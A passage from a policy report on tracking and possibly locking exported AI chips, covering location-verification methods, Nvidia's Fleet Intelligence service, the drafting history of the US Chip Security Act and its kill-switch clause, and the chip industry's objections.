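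Signals are cheap by the earlier IAPS estimates. A firmware update would cost under $1 million, and 100 to 500 landmarks, at about $25,000 each per year, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over the 360,000 delivered chips in the scenario above, the landmarks would cost about $7 to $35 per chip per year. Investigating suspicious readings would cost extra.

Inspectors can be fooled as well. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the defendants allegedly replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas bearing copied labels and serial numbers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A replica without the original chips could not have signed a landmark's challenge.

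Avellar and Grunewald rated six ways to check a chip's location, all of which they thought feasible within about a year:

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Low | Companies can forge papers and hide ownership |
| On-site inspection | High | High | Costs a lot of staff time; replicas can fool inspectors |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Moderate, mainly during set-up | AI can generate a false live feed |
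| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Moderate | Local staff control the camera |
| Recalling random chips at short notice | High | Moderate | Consulates need storage and trained staff |
| Timing signals | High | Low | Cannot see chips in transit |

Under the recall scheme, an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a specified chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. One US supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

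### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own software, an optional service that customers would install to monitor their chips' use, configuration and faults. An Nvidia official said it could also estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia told CNBC that the software did not let anyone disable a chip and that "there is no kill switch", in a statement republished by Vietnam Star.

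The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. A program on the customer's server collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. It works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips get cryptographic attestation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). This matters for relief because the H200 is a Hopper chip, and without a signed reply from the chip, Nvidia has to trust software on a machine that the customer controls. The demonstration on the H100, which is also a Hopper chip, suggests that Nvidia could close this gap.

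In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol in the service to become official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to its chips. The service remained voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

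On 30 November, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress, Nvidia extended the requirement to specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States. They must use Fleet Intelligence to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to the press release quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*).

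Nvidia said more than 100,000 chips were already covered, far fewer than BIS had approved for sale to China alone. Most were presumably enrolled voluntarily, which smugglers would not have done. The new rule addresses that, but Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia also disclosed no penalty for refusing. Its strongest sanction is probably to stop selling to a customer that refuses.

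### What a location check adds to an agreement with China

Location checks would make it harder for China to get around a halt in shipments. Chinese buyers could try to replace the 120,000 chips withheld in the earlier scenario by smuggling others through Malaysia or Singapore. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled in the past is more than five times what those 120,000 chips would provide. If chips in Malaysia and Singapore had to respond to a nearby landmark every week, the seller would soon know which customers' chips were missing and could stop supplying those customers, though the smuggled chips would keep working.

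The checks reveal much less about chips that China bought lawfully. To confirm that a chip is still in Shanghai, a verifier would want landmarks nearby, but any landmark in China would be on a network that the Chinese government can control. Landmarks outside China can only place the chip within a large circle. Seoul is about 870 kilometres from Shanghai, so the fastest possible reply takes 8.7 milliseconds. A reply that reached Seoul in 11 milliseconds could have come from Shanghai, Beijing or Osaka. Landmarks in other countries would narrow this down, but according to the design note, China's internet filtering and network structure will probably cause longer delays and odd routes.

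Better landmarks would still not show who is using a chip, which is the most important question. Moving a chip 30 kilometres, from a commercial data centre to a military one in the same city, changes the round-trip time by at most 0.3 milliseconds, well within the errors that researchers have measured. The owner may not need to move the chip at all, since a customer can use it from anywhere over the internet. Hoefer made this point about chips in Singapore, which might be serving a US company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using US chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

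Regular checks could, however, give early warning that China was about to break the agreement. If 20,000 chips in China stopped responding to checks in the same week, the United States would have reason to ask where they were and to send inspectors. A power cut or a new firewall rule could have the same effect, so a lack of response would not prove a violation. But if exports were running at 20,000 chips a month, noticing a violation three months sooner would keep 60,000 chips out of China.

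A location check only gives the seller information, so stopping a chip also requires a lock. The design note suggests that, once tests have shown the measurements to be reliable, chips could slow down or switch off after failing verification. A regulator could also require a recent location check before issuing the next operating licence, so that a chip that stopped responding would eventually be left without a valid licence and stop working.

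Combining location checks with Petrie's licensing design would mean giving up its offline renewals. The checks estimate distance from how quickly a chip replies, and a reply carried out on a storage device takes hours or days, too long to show how far away the chip is. Either Chinese operators would have to connect the chips to outside servers, or the regulator would have to renew their licences without knowing where the chips were.

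## The Chip Security Act: from possible disablement to tracking only

The location checks that Congress is now close to requiring began as half of a larger plan. In early May 2025 Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters that he wanted US regulators to write two sets of rules. One would let them track AI chips after sale and confirm that each was where its export licence allowed, and the other would stop chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed.

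The licences in Foster's start-up rule were export licences, not operating licences. A chip smuggled into Shenzhen would have no valid export licence and would not start, while a chip that China had bought lawfully would start as normal. To disable a lawfully exported chip with such a lock, BIS would have had to revoke the export licence and then send the revocation to the chip. Even then, a chip that checked its status only at start-up would have kept running until its owner restarted it.

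### The bill as introduced

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May. A week later Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) with Foster and six others. The eight sponsors were four Republicans and four Democrats. The two bills contained almost the same duties, but the Senate bill also involved the Secretary of Defense in the later studies.

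The House bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. The department could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, was in the hands of the wrong user, or had been tampered with. The department could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user.

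Disablement could have come in a second stage. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to study what else to add to the chips. The bill listed ways to prevent tampering, "workload verification methods", which check what kind of computing a chip is doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of "illicitly acquired" chips. The study would have to estimate what each method would cost, whether it would slow the chip or open new security holes, and how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat it on a large scale. Within two years of finishing the study, Commerce would have to require any mechanisms it had judged appropriate. If the bill had become law at the end of 2025, some form of lock could have been compulsory on chips by the end of 2028.

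Even this version was a poor fit for an agreement with China. In the scenario used so far, Chinese firms bought 360,000 chips legally before their government broke the agreement, so nobody acquired those chips illicitly. But the bill also required the study to cover any other method of preventing "unauthorized use", and the study's aims included any national security or foreign policy objective the Commerce Secretary thought appropriate. If the export licences had made compliance with the agreement a condition of use, a forbidden training run would arguably have been unauthorised. Commerce could then have arrived at offline licensing through the study, though slowly and only if it chose to.

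### Easier exports for secured chips

The bill also linked security features to looser export controls. Its opening section, a "sense of Congress" (a statement of opinion without legal force), raised the possibility of "increased flexibility in export controls" and of larger, faster shipments to "more international partners". A later clause would require Commerce to report to Congress every year for three years, starting two years after enactment, with any recommendations for allowing secured chips into more countries.

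This resembles the bargain the CNAS researchers proposed to chipmakers in 2024. Such a bargain matters for relief from export controls because buyers, too, have little reason to accept a lock unless it gets them chips they could not otherwise buy. The CNAS researchers wanted a firm commitment, but the bill offered only a recommendation, which BIS could ignore.

The opening section mentioned partners, but the reporting clause did not exclude any country, so Commerce could in principle have recommended easier exports to China. The recommendation would have covered only chips with the second-stage mechanisms, which might have included disablement. A country would therefore have received more chips on condition that they were harder to misuse. A reversible agreement also needs a way to tighten controls again if the country breaks its commitments, and the bill did not provide one.

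### How the lock left the bill

By 15 July 2025 the House sponsors had a draft substitute, also titled *Chip Security Act* (2025), with a new final clause. Under this clause, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require either location verification built into hardware or a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means a lock that stops a chip from working outside an approved area.

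The draft came about two weeks before the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 on 31 July, so China's public complaint cannot explain the clause. American chip companies are a likelier influence, since they had their own objections to built-in controls. When the bill later passed committee, Huizenga credited industry feedback and technical help from the administration.

The same draft doubled the first deadline to a year and widened the list of acceptable methods. Exporters could now rely on periodic audits at the buyer's site, or on certifications from a US company that kept control of the chips, as well as on timed signals. The draft also required chips to be "secured by" a mechanism, where the original had required them to be "outfitted with" one. Under the new wording, an inspector who visits once a year can secure a chip without any change to the chip itself.

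The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July, recommended that the Commerce Department and other offices work with industry to explore using location verification features on advanced chips to keep them out of countries of concern. The plan set no deadline and did not propose disabling chips. Supporters of the bill have cited it ever since as evidence that the administration is on their side.

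On 29 August Huizenga prepared the bill as an amendment to the annual defence act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). It no longer included the studies of workload verification and of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips. The draft was unfinished, and a drafter's question about what record Commerce was supposed to keep was still in the margin. The second stage remained compulsory, so if Commerce identified improvements to the security mechanisms, it had to require them within two years. Commerce also had to develop incentives for chipmakers, including faster export licensing for chips with the improvements.

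The August draft would also have let Commerce waive the requirements if foreign chips without them were undermining the law, but only after extending US export controls to those chips under the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The bill did not become law in 2025.

### The March 2026 vote

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0, as Huizenga announced in *UNANIMOUS*. The sponsors mainly cited chip smuggling. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House's select committee on China had concluded that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model. The select committee also pointed to two prosecutions, one from November 2025 over chips allegedly sent through Thailand and Malaysia, and one from March 2026 over billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

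Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued for the bill on military grounds. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), he said that "if we're going to export advanced AI chips", the United States needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them, and he called it "nonsensical" to give China any advantage in AI. Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee, presented chip tracking as a way to make the existing restrictions work, not as a condition for selling China more.

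The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) described the committee's text as requiring mechanisms that might include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. These attestations are statements by people at a company, not the cryptographic kind that a chip signs. The budget office expected BIS to need ten more employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million in total through 2031. That estimate covers only the government's costs, so the companies would presumably pay for any landmark servers.

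The March text probably contained the kill-switch clause too, because the clause appears in Huizenga's drafts from July and August 2025 and again in June 2026. The budget office also found provisions on audits and company statements in the March text, and those had entered the bill in the same July draft as the clause.

### The June 2026 amendment

Three months after the vote, Huizenga again tried to attach the bill to the annual defence act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, is longer and more cautious than the earlier versions. Commerce would begin an assessment on the day of enactment, report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. The rule could vary by region and company according to the risk of diversion.

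| | Introduced, May 2025 | Defence amendment, August 2025 | Defence amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must check | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern |
| Ways to comply | Any mechanism that verifies location | Audits, company statements, timed signals or others | The same, with stricter conditions on company statements |
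| Study of modifying illicitly acquired chips | Yes | No | No |
| Stronger mechanisms after a study | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "shall" require them | Commerce "may" require them |
| Kill switch | Not mentioned | Act does not require one | Act does not require one |
| Waiver | None | After controls on foreign chips, with 7 days' notice to Congress | After findings on competitiveness and security, with 30 days' notice |
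| Easier exports | Recommendations for chips with second-stage mechanisms | The same, plus faster licensing | Recommendations for chips with any approved mechanism |

The change from "shall" to "may" affects the second stage. Under the earlier texts, if the study had supported a stronger mechanism, a requirement would have followed. Under the June text, Commerce could complete the study, agree that a mechanism would work, and still not require it. The first assessment of improvements would be due two years after enactment, and any requirement could come up to two years after that.

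The waiver is also broad, though the Commerce Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security. The Secretary would also have to find that other export control powers had not dealt with the problem of rival foreign chips, and send Congress a quantitative analysis at least 30 days in advance. If Chinese-made chips became competitive abroad, chipmakers could argue for a waiver on those grounds.

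The June amendment made it easier to qualify for looser export controls. The 2025 bill tied Commerce's recommendations to chips with second-stage mechanisms. The amendment calls for recommendations in the first report, covering chips with any approved mechanism, which could be just a yearly audit. A country might become eligible for more chips without accepting any control over how long they run. The amendment also omits the opening statement about flexibility and international partners.

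### What the kill-switch clause leaves open

Under the clause, officials may not read the Act to "direct" the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch, which is narrower than a ban on requiring one. Another clause in the same list preserves the Secretary's existing enforcement powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports of this kind. BIS already attaches conditions to export licences, including rules on who may use an H200 remotely, and it could still make an operating licence on the chip a condition of a particular sale to China.

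It is less clear whether Commerce could also order a lock in the second stage. The amendment would let Commerce require any improvement it finds appropriate, and the studies must still cover ways to prevent unauthorised use. A determined Secretary could therefore argue that the amendment permits an expiring licence even if it does not direct Commerce to require one. Chipmakers would answer that Congress had specifically said it did not want kill switches. They might add that an expiring licence comes under the same clause, whatever it is called, because it hinders a chip's functionality.

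The hardware clause is less of an obstacle. Its June wording only stops the Act from mandating a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the chip. Petrie's first licensing design runs in firmware, and so does the software side of timed signals. Stronger designs, such as Petrie's security blocks, would need new silicon, but they control whether a chip can run and do not report its location.

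### Into the defence act

Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach bills to it that might otherwise wait for years. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved their own versions. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares their Asia provisions. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate version contained the Chip Security Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of stronger chips to China, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment from allied countries.

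The administration had offered lawmakers comments on the package but had not endorsed it. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*, citing Politico, reported that Nvidia and AMD lobbied against parts of the package and wanted changes to the Chip Security Act. On 12 November, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed over suspected smuggling to China, and the company maintains that it follows export rules. Foster said the episode had won the bill more support among his colleagues, according to Infobae. Huang returned as chief executive 11 days later, but the bill continued to advance.

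The last approval came on 3 December, shortly before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, agreed to include all three bills in the final defence package, and people familiar with the talks told Eastland that the bills had undergone "minimal changes". Both chambers still have to pass the package and the president has to sign it. Negotiators expected to release the text within days.

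The early descriptions indicate some of the clauses that survived. Eastland reported that the Act would make Commerce require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for chips sent abroad. That wording fits the later drafts better than the 2025 bill, because the later drafts allow chips to be counted during an audit instead of tracked. Infobae said explicitly in November that the Act would let officials find diverted chips but not disable them. With so few changes, the kill-switch clause has probably survived too. The released text will show whether it has, what the terms of the waiver are, and whether the second stage uses "shall" or "may". The last point matters most for a future agreement, because "shall" would oblige Commerce to act on whatever its own study recommended.

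### Foster's plan for 2027

Foster still wants the other half of his 2025 plan. He intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its operating licence before coming online, Infobae reported, relaying an interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster's party takes control of the House on 3 January, so the proposal has a better chance of a hearing than it did in 2025. But the 42–0 vote was for a bill from which Republicans and Democrats had both removed any lock, and Foster would have to win back support for one.

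A new Act could order what the present one leaves out, since the kill-switch clause only limits how officials read the Chip Security Act. The usefulness of Foster's bill for withdrawal would depend on details he has not published:

- If the licence never expires, a chip that has passed its check once has nothing left to lose. The lock would stop smuggled chips but would give the seller no way to take back lawful ones.
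- If a chip checks its licence only when it starts, an owner who expects a cut-off can avoid restarting it. A meter like Petrie's would close that gap.
- If the check needs a live connection to a server, a network failure could stop an honest owner's chips, which offline renewal would avoid.

Foster's licences would presumably apply to chips exported after his bill took effect, and chips sold to China before then would have no lock unless their owners agreed to install one.

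### What the Act would add to an agreement with China

Suppose the president signs the defence act at the end of December 2026 and the agreement in the earlier scenario takes effect at once, with 20,000 chips going to China each month. If the terms match the June amendment, Commerce would have until the end of 2027 to issue its rule, so up to 240,000 chips could arrive before any security mechanism was compulsory. In the second stage, Commerce would have until the end of 2028 to study improvements and until the end of 2030 to require them. China would receive the last of its 480,000 chips at the end of 2028, so even if Commerce used its discretion to order an operating licence, all of them could be in place two years before the order took effect.

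The June text also has an odd result for chips sold to China lawfully. The mechanism has to show whether someone has "illegally diverted" a chip to a destination of concern, a category that covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A licensed H200 in Shanghai is therefore already in a destination of concern. If its owner passed it to a military institute across the city, that would break the terms of the export licence, but the chip would not have reached a new destination. The 2025 bill dealt with this better because it required exporters to report a change of user as well as a change of place.

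The available methods would work less well in China than elsewhere. A company statement counts only if a US company keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal, which rules out chips that a Chinese firm owns and runs. On-site audits need the Chinese government's cooperation, and in the scenario that government has just turned inspectors away. Timed signals from outside China can place a chip only within a large area. The amendment also requires Commerce to be flexible in countries with data localisation laws, which restrict sending data abroad. China has such laws, so Commerce might accept a weaker mechanism there.

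The Act would do more to enforce a halt to future shipments, because it would require exporters to check for smuggling in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

The Act would also provide some of the groundwork for a lock. An issuer of operating licences needs to know which chips exist, who holds them and how to reach those holders, and Commerce could build that record. If exporters chose timed signals, their chips would need firmware that signs messages with a protected key, which an issuer could also use to check a chip before renewing its licence. But exporters could choose audits from the start, and those who did would have no reason to build in the firmware or the key.

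None of these provisions would stop the 360,000 chips already in China from working. To be able to stop chips after they are sold, the Commerce Department would have to use its older powers to write an operating licence into the terms of sale before the first chip shipped.

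## Nvidia's and the chip industry's case against built-in controls

The Commerce Department could make an operating licence a condition of sale, but a chipmaker would have to build it, and Nvidia has publicly rejected anything like it. Its chief security officer, David Reber, gave the company's reasons in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post on its blog in early August 2025, days after the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips* suggested that Reber was writing for US lawmakers at least as much as for Beijing. Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, and Taipei Times (2025) reported that in the same week Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said officials were discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking.

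Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches and should not have any. He defined these as built-in controls that can "remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent". That definition does not cover an expiring licence, because an owner who loads a new file every few weeks knows about the control. But most of his arguments are broader than his definition, and some also apply to licences and location checks.

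### A single point of failure

Security engineers try to protect a system with several layers, so that one failure does not expose all of it. Reber argued that a switch built into every chip does the opposite, because anyone who gains control of it controls all the chips. He called such a feature "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

This objection is strong against a remote switch but weaker against an expiring licence, because a thief with the signing key could renew licences but could not shut down any chips.

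An attacker could stop chips that rely on expiring licences by blocking renewals until the licences run out, for example by disabling the issuer's computers. If licences last 91 days, renewal dates are evenly spread and owners hold no spares, a two-week outage would stop about 15 per cent of the chips. If licences last 6.8 days, it would stop all of them. A seller would want short licences so that it could withdraw them quickly, but they make the issuer a more tempting target.

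A location check cannot stop a chip from working, but it adds software that communicates with the outside world. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law warned that the Chip Security Act would create new vulnerabilities this way. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Act, replied in *The Chip Security Act* that data-centre chips can already attest to their configuration and report their temperature and power use. A location check would use the same channels. Software experts told Reuters that location checks need not weaken a chip's security, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Any new software can contain bugs, but Nvidia has accepted that risk in Fleet Intelligence, its own monitoring service.

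### The Clipper chip

Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed and the Clinton administration introduced in 1993. The government kept a copy of each chip's unique secret key so that investigators could decrypt a suspect's calls, an arrangement called key escrow. The chips cost $16 to $26 each, and the administration encouraged manufacturers to adopt them voluntarily. According to CPO Magazine, very few did, apart from AT&T and some makers of niche products.

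In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the escrow. At the start of a call, the sending chip transmitted a block of data from which investigators could recover the call's key. The receiving chip decrypted the call only if the block passed a 16-bit check, which a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A caller could try random blocks until one passed. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but investigators could not recover its key from the block. The government dropped the project in 1996.

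Blaze's attack let owners shut the government out but gave strangers no access, so it is better evidence that an owner can defeat a government's control than that a criminal can hijack it. The attack is a serious warning for anyone designing an operating licence, although Petrie's licences do not share this weakness because nobody can guess a modern digital signature by trial and error.

A later NSA project supports Reber's point about hijacking better. The security company RSA accepted a $10 million contract to include a component called Dual EC in some of its products, and the NSA could exploit a hidden weakness in it. In 2015 investigators found malicious code in a line of firewalls that used Dual EC. Hackers, whom they suspected of working for China, had turned the weakness to their own use. Unlike an operating licence, which everyone concerned would know about, the weakness in Dual EC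 was secret.

The Action Fund argues that location checks differ from Clipper because they need no new hardware, cannot read what a chip is computing, and would be run openly by companies. Like location checks, an operating licence would count a chip's work without seeing its content, but it would avoid new hardware only if it ran in firmware. The third difference does not apply to a licence, because a US regulator would decide whether a foreign company's chips could keep running. A licence also depends on a central secret, as Clipper's escrow did.

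The comparison with the Clipper chip weakens the commercial case for built-in controls most. The US government announced in 1993 that it would hold the chip's decryption keys, and buyers still stayed away because they could get encryption without escrow. Disclosing a control answers the objection that it is hidden, but doesn't make customers want the product. A Chinese company would have more reason than a phone maker in 1993 to accept the terms if the licence came with a chip it could not otherwise buy.

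### Controls that the buyer has accepted

Reber accepted that phone owners can use "find my phone" or erase a lost phone remotely. He wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The Action Fund quotes this sentence to defend location checks but leaves out the word "optional". Under the Chip Security Act, exporters would have to choose some form of check, and a buyer who refused it might not get the chips.

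An operating licence would be mandatory and outside the user's control, because a buyer who could turn it off would do so after breaking the agreement. The buyer would have to consent when buying the chip, knowing what could stop the chip from working and who would decide.

Businesses already accept terms like these. Companies manage their servers remotely, and Intel sells On Demand licences. Nvidia licenses the software that lets several virtual machines share one data-centre chip, and a virtual machine without a valid licence runs more slowly. But these sellers want to keep paying customers' systems running. A regulator might stop renewing a customer's licences because of something the customer's government had done, and the customer could not get them back by paying.

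Reber compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Some American car lenders install devices that stop a car from starting if the borrower misses payments. Borrowers agree to this because they might not get the loan otherwise, and a Chinese buyer might similarly accept a lock to get a Blackwell chip.

### Flaws fixed in silicon

Reber's objection that a hardwired switch would be "a permanent flaw" is strongest against designs like Petrie's security blocks, which are part of the chip's circuits. Reber cited Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that could let one program read another's data, as cases where governments and industry united to remove a weakness. But such a weakness is hard to remove once it is in the silicon. Chipmakers could not rebuild the processors already sold, so they reduced the danger with software and firmware updates,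 some of which slowed the processors.

Firmware locks and location software are easier to repair than hardware locks, because the maker can sign a new version. But updates would mostly protect honest owners from faults that lock them out of their chips, since an owner trying to evade the controls would not install them.

A hardware lock could also outlast its purpose. Even if China kept to the agreement and both governments wanted to remove the restriction, owners would still need a new licence after every restart for the rest of the chip's life, because Petrie's blocks start with no allowance each time the chip powers on. The issuer could end this requirement by publishing the secret key that signs the licences, which would let owners sign their own. Publishing the key would free every chip that relied on it, so chips sold to different countries would need different keys to be released separately.

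### Users who did nothing wrong

Reber began by listing machines that contain Nvidia chips, including CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar, DNA sequencers and casino machines. He did not explain how a switch would harm their users, but the obvious worry is that someone could stop a hospital's scanner as easily as a military computer.

Many of the machines on the list, such as game consoles, use chips well below the performance that the Chip Security Act covers, and the licensing proposals are for data-centre chips. But hospitals can depend on data-centre chips too. If Alibaba's H200s stopped working, any medical service that a hospital ran on them would also stop.

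Expiring licences raise this problem even when they work as intended, while location checks raise it only if a failed check also stops the chip. In the scenario above, the Chinese government breaks the agreement, and the companies that own most of the 360,000 chips may have had no say. Since each licence names one chip, a regulator could keep renewing licences for chips that serve hospitals. But the regulator could not see what those chips were computing, and the government could move them to the forbidden training run.

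### What a lock would cost in trust

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object. Transformer reported that the company sees tracking and backdoors as the same problem, because either could make overseas customers distrust its products and buy elsewhere. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece from March 2026, made a similar case against tracking and recommended giving BIS more money and staff instead.

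The Action Fund argues that the lack of tracking reduces sales too. It says that if the United States cannot tell where chips go, it must either restrict exports to any country with a smuggling problem or accept the smuggling, and that the restrictions push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced restrictions on shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Nvidia had warned in July that the proposed restrictions could have "a material impact on our business". However, tracking would not remove every reason for such restrictions, because it does not reveal when Chinese companies use chips remotely.

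Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from China, as Eastland reported, so permission to sell locked Blackwell chips could only add to its sales there. The risk is that customers in Germany or Saudi Arabia would suspect that their chips contained the same lock. Nvidia could reduce this risk by making a separate chip for the agreement, as it did with the H20. The suspicion might remain even then, since the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over a chip that, according to the company, had no kill switch.

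### "Potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia and AMD, has focused on whether the technology works. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), issued on 3 March, three weeks before the House committee vote, its president, John Neuffer, said the association could not support mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The statement also called the features costly and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips.

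Neuffer was right that the methods are untested on a large scale, but by then the House sponsors' drafts also accepted yearly audits, which need no on-chip technology. The SIA and other trade groups had made similar points in a July 2025 letter to the committee and asked for a technical review before any law. They wanted proof that the technology worked "at a global deployment scale". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund called this demand a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. The trade groups also pointed out that many data centres have no internet connection. That is a problem for timed signals, but Petrie designed his operating licence to work offline.

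The SIA was objecting to tracking, but its doubts about readiness apply more strongly to expiring licences. Researchers have tried location checks on an Nvidia H100, while nobody has built a working operating licence for an AI chip. An agreement could therefore start with a trial. If China were due 20,000 chips a month for two years, the first month's delivery could be used to test, before the other 460,000 shipped, whether the lock wrongly stopped honest owners from using their chips.

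Chip companies have sounded more confident in private about tracking, according to Bill Foster. In May 2025 he told Reuters that much of the technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that when technical discussions turned to the bill's requirements, Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster had nothing in writing and did not ask why the company wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

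Foster co-sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in showing that it is practical. Even if he remembers the conversation exactly, the remark was about tracking, not how well a check would work against an owner determined to cheat. Nvidia's own software is better evidence that tracking is feasible, and the Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

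In early October, MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia about tracking. The company avoided the question and said the diversion found by authorities and the media was insignificant next to the computing capacity China already had, Infobae reported. That comparison covers only detected cases, and Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggling is much higher.

The industry is also divided. After Neuffer's statement, a group of companies, including GeoComply, which sells location checks, signed a letter supporting the bill, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

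### Nvidia's new position

In 2025 Reber defended monitoring software on the grounds that it was optional, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for specialist AI cloud companies abroad. In the same announcement, Nvidia said it had "confidence in Congress" to limit which chips, and how many, could go to countries of concern. Reuters called this a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter controls.

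The announcement also said that Nvidia had "always supported" giving American and allied customers first access to leading chips. But Eastland reported that in 2025 the company led the lobbying against the Gain AI Act, a bill to give US companies priority over Chinese buyers. When the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, raised this at the Senate hearing on 3 December, Jensen Huang said he did not recall calling the bill "detrimental" to the United States.

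At the same hearing, Huang acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips had reached China illegally and blamed "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had broken no export laws. In his opening statement, he said he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

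None of the measures Nvidia announced would let anyone stop a chip from working. Huang told senators that the company's general counsel had put Megaspeed, the Singapore customer under investigation for smuggling, on a no-sale list after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked. That ended new sales to Megaspeed but did not affect the chips it already had.

Nvidia's new stance could still matter for an agreement with China. If Congress allowed Blackwell sales there only with an operating licence on each chip, Nvidia could still object to the design, but it would have a harder time arguing that Congress should not set such a condition.

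## China's objections and the H20 case

Even if Congress required a lock and Nvidia built it, Chinese companies would still need their government's consent to buy the locked chips. Beijing's handling of the H20 in 2025 is the closest precedent for how it would respond. Nvidia says the chip has no kill switch, and no US law required one. Chinese regulators objected anyway, partly because US lawmakers had begun to discuss such controls.

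### The summons of 31 July 2025

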